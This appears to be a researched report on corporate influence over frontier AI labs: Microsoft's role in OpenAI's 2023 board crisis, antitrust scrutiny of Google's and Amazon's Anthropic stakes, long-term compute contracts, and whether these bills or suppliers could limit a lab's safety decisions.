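Google's investment in Anthropic also came up in the US government's case over Google's monopoly in internet search. In November 2024, the Department of Justice proposed that the court force Google to sell its stakes in competing AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the proposal in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. Instead, it asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September 2025, the judge's decision on remedies let Google keep its Anthropic stake.

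If Google had been forced to sell its stake in Anthropic, it would have lost its claim on Anthropic's profits, but Anthropic would still have needed Google's chips. The sale could also have made Anthropic more dependent on Amazon, at least until Anthropic found another large investor. Competition authorities that want to reduce a partner's influence would therefore have to look at supply contracts as well as shares.

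### Could regulators look again?

The CMA published its full decision in April 2025, the last entry in the official case timetable, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. A new inquiry would need a new deal that increased a partner's level of control.

Anthropic is now much less likely to be too small for the CMA to review its partnerships. It had revenue of $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. If 1% of that came from the UK, it would be $286 million, more than three times the £70 million threshold that ended the Amazon inquiry. The CMA would still have to show that a new investment had given Amazon or Google material influence over Anthropic. Non-voting shares make this harder, but the Microsoft decision shows that a company can have a great deal of influence without a board seat.

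## What did Microsoft's part in OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis show?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. Microsoft had no seat or vote on that board. Its contracts let it veto some decisions, such as a merger, but apparently not the choice of chief executive. The episode is the clearest test of what a partner can do without formal power over a lab's directors.

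Most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which also named Microsoft and went to trial in spring 2026. Several of the people involved testified under oath, and the exhibits include texts they sent during the crisis. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

### From the dismissal to the job offer

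The directors did not consult Microsoft or any other investor before they acted, according to trial notes by Lopatto (2026). Microsoft got 10 to 15 minutes' warning. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Satya Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, shortly before the directors told Altman at noon. Greg Brockman lost his board seat the same day and resigned as OpenAI's president. Microsoft publicly backed the new leadership. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that the company remained committed "to Mira and the team".

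Microsoft was privately preparing an alternative. On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take on OpenAI's staff, match their pay and replace the shares they would lose. That was almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

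Nadella also joined the bargaining with the board. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement proposed by Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, with colleagues, to lead a new research team. He welcomed Shear in the same statement.

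Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary. Murati signed first, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella publicly signalled on Monday that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance.

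Much less is public about what other investors did. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, attacked the directors in print for their "religion of 'effective altruism'" (Fortune, 2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about advanced AI. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. The offer was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

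### Who would sit on the new board

On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. The court released their texts with the names blacked out, but most of the names became public when Nadella testified. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google Cloud, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024.

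Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Altman proposed a three-person board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers got the seat after Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept the plan and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both accounts are consistent with the formal rules. But Altman was deciding which boards he would accept and checking his choices with Microsoft, so a candidate Microsoft firmly opposed had little chance. Musk's lawyer described the result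 as a for-profit company "essentially choosing" a nonprofit's directors. That overstates Microsoft's role, given Summers's appointment, but Microsoft clearly influenced the choice.

Musk's lawyers also asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Altman seems to have had similar preferences. Before the crisis, the board had considered four AI safety researchers as directors. Toner testified that Altman helped to deadlock those discussions and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Microsoft was therefore not solely responsible for the lack of safety specialists on the new board. OpenAI later added one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee.

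### The reasons the directors gave

The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave more detail under oath. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the decision to fire him, three of which concerned internal safety reviews. For example, she said that Altman had wrongly told the board that three improvements to GPT-4 had all passed review.

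Staff heard almost none of this at the time. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation either, and called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team this. Toner said Murati kept waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise that "she was the wind". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

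The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. McCauley's testimony fits that finding only if misleading a board about safety reviews counts as a problem of trust rather than safety. The firm also found that the previous directors had been entitled to remove Altman, though his conduct did not require it. It criticised them for acting quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

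The summary did not assess Microsoft's job offer. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

### Why the board gave way

Staff were threatening to leave before Microsoft made its offer public. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares to Thrive and the other buyers. The board had also given staff little reason to think it was right to fire him.

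Microsoft's offer to hire the whole team under the same leaders made the staff's threat to quit easier to carry out. An employee who quits a start-up usually loses any unvested shares and cannot be sure that colleagues will follow. Staff may not have known how much Microsoft was prepared to pay, since the $25 billion estimate came out later in the court case, but they knew it could afford to hire them.

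Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threats of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Her account matters because she was one of the directors under pressure, but having lost, she has some reason to blame outside pressure instead of her own board's mistakes.

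Nadella described the offer to hire Altman and his colleagues as a response to a walkout that was already coming. He wanted to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also testified that he was trying to help the board get control of its employees, and that hiring them was not his preferred outcome. This is plausible because Microsoft had what he called a "massive dependency" on OpenAI.

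Toner and Nadella contradict each other less than they seem to, because he was explaining why Microsoft made the offer and she was explaining its effect on the board. Microsoft could have made the offer only to protect its investment and still have forced the directors to give in.

Sutskever's explanation for changing sides did not depend on Microsoft. He thought the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his decision to support Altman's return "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. His shares were worth about $4 billion, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

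### Could the board have held out without the offer?

Employees had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Salesforce (Fortune, 2023). Altman could probably have raised money for a new company, and Google and xAI would have hired many of the researchers. So the board would probably have lost many employees even if Microsoft had done nothing.

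None of these alternatives would have kept the team's work going so smoothly. Salesforce did not build frontier models. A new company would have needed months to find enough chips and would have had no licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had the chips and the licence, so Nadella could claim that month that it could carry on without OpenAI.

This mattered especially to directors whose duty was to a mission rather than to shareholders. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who hold that view are hard to pressure with the threat of losing the company. But after Microsoft's offer, refusing to reinstate Altman might not have stopped or even slowed the work, because the same people could have moved to a company that no nonprofit controlled.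 That is probably what Toner meant by the changed calculus.

The board did explore another option. On the weekend of the dismissal, it held a call with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended quickly. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. She publicly denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors had favoured a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At the trial, she called the merger one option worth considering among several difficult ones.

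Without Microsoft's offer, the directors could probably have held out longer and bargained for better terms. They still won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until 2024. Even without the offer, keeping Altman out of the company permanently would have been much harder, since so many employees wanted him back. There is strong evidence that Microsoft's offer affected the outcome, but not that it was decisive.

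Microsoft never had to spend the $25 billion, because nobody needed to take up its offer once Altman was back. The offer worked because people believed it. GeekWire's account of the documents describes no threat to cut off OpenAI's money or servers.

### The verdict on Microsoft

Musk claimed that Microsoft aided and abetted a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, meaning its duty to use donations for its original purpose. In January 2026, the judge let that claim go to trial because there was a genuine dispute about what Microsoft had known. She relied on evidence about Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI's mission, donors and plans to become more commercial, and not on the events of November 2023, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

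On May 18, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors had answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). The testimony and texts are therefore far more informative than the verdict, which is not evidence of whether Microsoft acted properly during the crisis.

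### A dismissal that did not last

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. No court or investor overturned its decision, and he returned only because the directors agreed to it. But a board also needs the company to keep working after a dismissal, and OpenAI's directors could not count on support from the staff, the share buyers, Microsoft or even the interim chief executive they had chosen.

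The board might have kept more of OpenAI's staff if it had published specific evidence, lined up a willing successor and spoken to Microsoft first. But telling Microsoft early would have been risky, because Microsoft could have warned Altman or started organising against the plan sooner.

Microsoft's success also depended on wanting the same thing as Altman and most of his employees. A job offer would do little for a partner that wanted to remove a popular chief executive or force through a change the staff opposed. The episode is not good evidence about Microsoft's attitude to safety, because the directors' complaint was mainly about honesty and, by Nadella's account, they never gave him the details.

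OpenAI has since added other cloud suppliers, so it depends less on Microsoft for computing power. That would not necessarily help a future board in the same position. Employees who want to leave together need only one company with enough money and chips to take them on, and more companies could do that in 2026 than in 2023. However, a rival without Microsoft's licence would have to start without OpenAI's models.

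## How do long-term compute contracts limit a lab's choices?

A lab can delay a powerful model, but it will owe its cloud companies the same minimum payments whether or not it has a new model to sell. It may find, as OpenAI's board did after firing Sam Altman in 2023, that having the power to make a decision is not enough to sustain it.

### How a minimum-spend commitment works

If a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion a year with a cloud company but uses only $7 billion of computing, it must still pay the remaining $3 billion. People in the industry call this extra payment a true-up. According to Zinner, Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include one, subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions".

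How much a slow period costs a lab depends partly on how often the supplier totals the lab's spending. If the supplier totals it over the whole contract, the lab can make up for a bad half-year later. If the supplier totals it every year, the lab pays for capacity it didn't use that year.

Labs accept these terms partly because short-term compute costs more. Anthropic told investors that the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts, Rijo reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario,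 near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Headlines about compute deals often confuse the minimum a lab must pay with other kinds of commitment. An "up to" figure is a maximum, and the lab may pay much less. A cancellable contract binds the lab only until the earliest date it can leave, even if the announced total covers several more years.

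### When Anthropic can leave

The table uses contract terms reported by Zinner and Sean.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
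| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for extra TPU capacity | Estimated at $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

Google's minimum rose from about $114.5 billion in Anthropic's October 26 filing to $121.3 billion a week later. Sean calculates that the three minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. That is about half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

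These terms limit which suppliers Anthropic can use as well as how much it spends. If Anthropic disliked a cloud company's prices, or the way it handled Claude's safeguards, it could move its work elsewhere but would still owe the contract's minimum payment, in effect paying twice for the same computing. A threat to leave is therefore not very convincing until the contract is nearly over, unless the supplier has broken it.

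Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is slightly more flexible because Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. A lab that wanted to cut back could use such delays to do so, but it could not plan on them.

SpaceXAI's contract has the largest gap between the announced figure and the firm one. In June 2026 it was worth $1.25 billion a month, and from about August either side could give 90 days' notice to end it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the earliest exits had moved to early April and the end of May 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from October 2026 until the end of May, it would owe about $25 billion, a fifth of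 the announced $120.5 billion. SpaceX can leave on the same notice, so Anthropic also risks losing the capacity.

### How firm is the $900 billion?

Anthropic reported total commitments of $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. AIStockWire notes that the total includes an estimated $451.2 billion for signed leases that had not started by the end of September.

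Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. When the total was $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it came from agreements that someone had a right to end or that still depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. Only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first year, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). These agreements made up about 24% of the total but only 6% of the first year's payments. Anthropic therefore has much more freedom to change its plans for the 2030s than to cut its bills during a delay next spring.

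The total also leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months of sales at its third-quarter pace. It has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with spending minimums by offering lower prices.

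### What OpenAI has promised

AIStockWire's count of $730.4 billion for OpenAI comes from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The largest contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion. Amazon's share is about $138 billion, after subtracting Anthropic's minimum from Amazon's total for both labs. Another $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Cerebras, a chipmaker. Most of the rest is the $250 billion Azure commitment.

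OpenAI can cancel parts of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts. Public information doesn't show whether it can cancel the other $688 billion, so it could have more or less freedom than Anthropic.

Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* that the Oracle contract runs for five years. The contract averages $60 billion a year, although the early bills will probably be lower because Oracle is still building the data centres. OpenAI expected revenue of only about $36 billion in 2026.

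In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which it presented as more moderate than its earlier plans. A July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure also covers infrastructure, which may explain part of the increase. Both figures are plans, and a company that lowers its plan is still bound by the contracts it has signed.

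The clearest cuts were to Nvidia's promises to OpenAI. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent, which is usually not binding, to invest $100 billion. It took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that in August Nvidia also reduced a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

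No public document shows that OpenAI reduced a signed compute contract in 2026. On November 20, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI and that any media report to the contrary was wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The announcement answers doubts about whether Oracle can afford to build the data centres, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI can afford to pay for them.

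### What a six-month delay would cost

Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 30, 2026 total $70.7 billion, or $5.9 billion a month. That is slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter, $5.7 billion, and almost 80% more than the $3.3 billion a month it spent on compute and infrastructure in that quarter. Payments and accounting costs do not match exactly, but Anthropic has clearly ordered capacity for a much larger business than it had in September.

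Suppose Anthropic finished a major model and held it back for six months. If revenue stayed flat, the compute bills alone would exceed revenue by $1.4 billion over that time. If revenue fell by a quarter because customers moved to competitors' better models, the gap would be $9.9 billion.

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations leaves roughly $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month. Some of this remainder is probably pay in shares, so the cash cost is lower.

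| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $5.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Monthly compute and infrastructure bills | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Other monthly costs | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Shortfall over six months | $12.8 billion | $21.2 billion |
| How long $117 billion would last at that rate | 55 months | 33 months |
| The same, with the higher bills due after September 2027 | 27 months | 22 months |

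The $117 billion is what Anthropic expected to keep from its share offering and private sale. The last row accounts for growing bills, because EconoTimes' figures imply an average of about $9.8 billion a month between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. Together, these funds could cover even the higher bills for between three and four years.

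Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for six months, which would use between 5% and 9% of its combined reserves.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask for a similar calculation, based on a 90-day delay, before they approve a launch. It would show which computing bills would continue and whether using a safeguard would set off a financial crisis. At Anthropic, a 90-day delay would cost $6–11 billion, about half as much as a six-month delay.

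### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. At that growth rate, the company would bring in about $61 billion over the next two quarters, compared with $34 billion if revenue stayed flat. The $27 billion difference exceeds the shortfall in either column. However, growth was already slowing, and a new model would account for only part of the growth.

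Some customers who left during a delay might never come back, and lower revenue could put Google's conditional financing out of reach.

Other omissions make a delay look more expensive than it would be. Anthropic could give notice to SpaceXAI, although it is unclear how much of the $70.7 billion that would save. The calculation also assumes that other costs stay the same, but some, such as cloud marketplaces' fees, would fall with sales.

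### Do fixed bills push labs to release sooner?

The argument that long-term compute contracts limit a lab's choices is that a lab with large fixed bills needs revenue to pay them, and new models bring in revenue. Anthropic's prospectus makes the first point when it says "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

But a lab owes these bills whether or not it releases a model, so strictly speaking, waiting costs it only revenue. It would lose that revenue under any kind of contract, but a long-term one also stops it from saving money on computing it no longer needs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion serving customers, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. If it could stop paying for unused computing, a lost dollar of sales would cost it about 85 cents, but with a fixed bill it loses the full dollar. This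 gives a lab an incentive to release sooner, though not a very large one.

Competition probably limits a lab's choices more than compute contracts do. A lab that owned all its servers and had no debts would still lose customers if a rival released a better model first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If Anthropic rushed a release, it would be very hard to tell whether it did so because of its rivals or its cloud bills.

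Fixed bills matter much more if a lab might run out of money, because executives who must choose between releasing a model that may be unsafe and losing the company will find reasons to think the model is safe. Larger reserves make that choice less likely, and the two labs differ in how much they have.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030, even if its revenue grows almost tenfold. That averages $4.6 billion a month, which it has to get from its reserves, investors or lenders. A delayed model could make new investors hesitate, so the bills probably put more pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic.

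Anthropic's position will also weaken if its revenue stops growing, because its bills will keep rising. Amodei's planning for low growth should help, since a six-month delay might affect the company's finances much as weak demand would. But Amodei described that approach before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI, and the company may have become less cautious after its revenue grew more than tenfold in a year.

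### Could a lab use the spare capacity?

If a lab holds back a model, it can use the servers for something else. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it paid extra for short-term compute, so it could easily use the freed servers. It could run more safety tests on the delayed model, serve more customers with older models, or stop buying short-term capacity, which would save up to $5 billion a quarter.

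This makes a delayed release less wasteful, but it helps less with a pause in development. Once a lab has promised to pay for servers, using them costs almost nothing extra, and the most obvious use is to train the next model. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. A lab could therefore keep a model from the public for safety reasons while using it on those servers to build a more capable one.

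Safety research could use some of the capacity, but it also needs researchers, and a lab cannot hire thousands of them for a six-month pause. A lab that stopped training altogether would have to leave a lot of expensive equipment idle or find someone else to use it.

### Would suppliers renegotiate?

A supplier that depends on a lab has good reason to be flexible. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle's shares fell by 6% and CoreWeave's by 8% on October 8, the day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was lower than many investors had thought. Oracle had already warned in a filing that its spending on data centres for customers such as OpenAI might never pay off, according to ServerNews' *Oracle признала, что может прогореть на ИИ ЦОД* (2026). If OpenAI asked to postpone some payments, Oracle might agree rather than lose its largest customer. But Oracle has borrowed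 to build the data centres and has to pay its lenders, so it could not wait very long.

Labs and suppliers often change their contracts. Google and Anthropic amended their agreement several times between March and October 2026, and SpaceX and Anthropic rewrote theirs within months. But in both cases, Anthropic ended up promising more. There is no public example of a cloud company forgiving part of a frontier lab's minimum commitment.

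The compute shortage would help a lab that paused alone, because its suppliers could take back some of its capacity and resell it. The suppliers would lose little and might get a better price.

If all labs paused together, they would all want to cut back on compute. Suppliers would have nobody to sell the spare capacity to, so they would have much more reason to insist on their contractual minimums than if one lab paused alone. But customers would have no newer model to switch to, so each lab would probably keep most of its revenue.

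### Is there an exception for safety?

No published account of these contracts describes a term that lets a lab stop paying while it pauses a model for safety reasons. Anthropic can end its three minimum-spend contracts only because of something the supplier has done or failed to do. The "adjustments and exceptions" for Google and Amazon could cover a safety pause, but they more likely cover ordinary problems such as outages and late delivery.

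A pause ordered by a government might be treated differently from one a lab chose. Many commercial contracts excuse a company that cannot meet its obligations because of events beyond its control, though they often still require it to pay money it owes. A voluntary pause would not normally count as such an event.

Nor does any public record connect a particular release date to these bills, though most of Anthropic's large contracts date only from 2026.

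In the one documented case of a lab accepting a delay, Anthropic postponed the main training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures like this could slow its revenue growth. The case is good evidence that fixed compute bills do not always prevent a lab from delaying. But the delay was short, and Anthropic could use the servers for other work in the meantime. It would be much harder to hold back a finished model for half a year while customers left for a competitor.

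Anthropic may face such a test fairly soon. The November filing that raised its minimum with Google also warned that its models might "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety requirements.

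## Can a supplier withhold computing power, and has one done so?

Contracts oblige labs to pay for computing power and suppliers to deliver it, but suppliers have more flexibility. They can build slowly, serve their own products first or, in some cases, end the contract by giving notice. Frontier labs have repeatedly failed to get the capacity they wanted. However, there is no clear public example of a supplier withholding capacity to change a frontier lab's behaviour, on safety or anything else.

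Shortages make it hard to judge whether a supplier is withholding computing power to control a lab. A supplier with more orders than chips cannot fill them all, and one with spare chips may still hold out for a better price. A supplier is using supply as a means of control only if it makes capacity depend on what the lab does with its models or its business. The lab may not be able to tell these cases apart, because in each one it is waiting for servers.

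### OpenAI's complaints about Microsoft

In 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for more computing power than some Microsoft executives wanted to provide. Altman proposed a deal worth about $300 million at Azure's list prices, to build on a bot that had beaten a professional player of the video game Dota 2. Court documents described by Techyes include a reply that the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue. Executives also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon". This was ordinary haggling, and OpenAI already had some bargaining power because it might leave.

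The better-known dispute came in 2024. The Information, in a report quoted by Siegler, said that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told some shareholders that Microsoft had not moved fast enough. The Decoder reported that Altman feared falling behind xAI, which was building a huge data centre in Memphis. OpenAI had announced its first deal with Oracle that June, with little involvement from Microsoft. In October, OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company would do more to find its own data centres and chips.

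Press reports give different reasons for Microsoft's slowness. Shortage was probably one of them, since Microsoft was itself renting capacity and, according to Fortune, was one of CoreWeave's two largest customers in 2024. But Northeast Herald described Microsoft as more hesitant to provide money and computing after the board crisis of November 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* mentions a later report that Microsoft had dropped two large data-centre deals because it did not want to support more training for ChatGPT. If these accounts are right, Microsoft was deciding how much to risk on one loss-making customer. Neither account describes Microsoft asking OpenAI to change anything in return for more servers.

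The delays mattered more because Microsoft also had a say over where else OpenAI could get computing power. Techyes' *Microsoft is letting OpenAI get its own AI compute now* reports that in January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal and "approved" OpenAI's building of extra capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI then signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave for nearly $12 billion, and then another for up to $4 billion. Windows Central's *There are people inside both companies that hate this thing* reports that OpenAI also launched Stargate, a data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and agreed to rent servers from Google. Altman said around this time that OpenAI was no longer short of computing power.

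Microsoft's control over computing power was still part of the argument about OpenAI's restructuring later that year. OpenAI's executives considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. By early 2026, OpenAI had many suppliers, and Microsoft was objecting to its deal with Amazon, mainly over Frontier, a platform for teams of AI agents, according to Tom's Hardware.

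The best evidence that Microsoft used its supply of computing power to influence OpenAI's conduct is still the UK competition regulator's finding that Microsoft's control of computing had affected whom OpenAI could sell to and work with. The finding concerns OpenAI's commercial conduct, and what Microsoft asked for is not public.

### Anthropic rents from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its Grok models. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic immediately used the capacity to raise customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

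Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He had often called the company "Misanthropic", but wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) points out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

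It is unclear whether the contract contains such a right. SpaceX's prospectus described the agreements two weeks later, in a passage that Willison quotes, and mentioned only that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX could therefore leave for any reason, such as wanting the chips, wanting more money or Musk disliking something Anthropic had done. A separate right based on harm would add something only if it applied earlier or allowed a faster cut-off.

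Musk said in late May that SpaceX had asked for the deal's short term because it might need the capacity back if computing became "super tight", and he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". He wrote in a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. In July he said he would not sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

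PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, reorganised systems and slower service. The rent is now due to reach about two and a half times its level when that estimate was made. If the cost of moving grew in proportion, it would be roughly $7–12 billion.

Anthropic might also struggle to find enough replacement capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year at the full rate, while it expects to pay about $45.8 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. These figures probably overstate SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing, because short-term capacity costs more. Even so, no supplier could easily replace that much capacity in 90 days.

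SpaceX would also lose a great deal if it withheld computing power. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence and has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects, including its image generator. So far, SpaceX has limited its own products' computing power to serve its customers, rather than the reverse.

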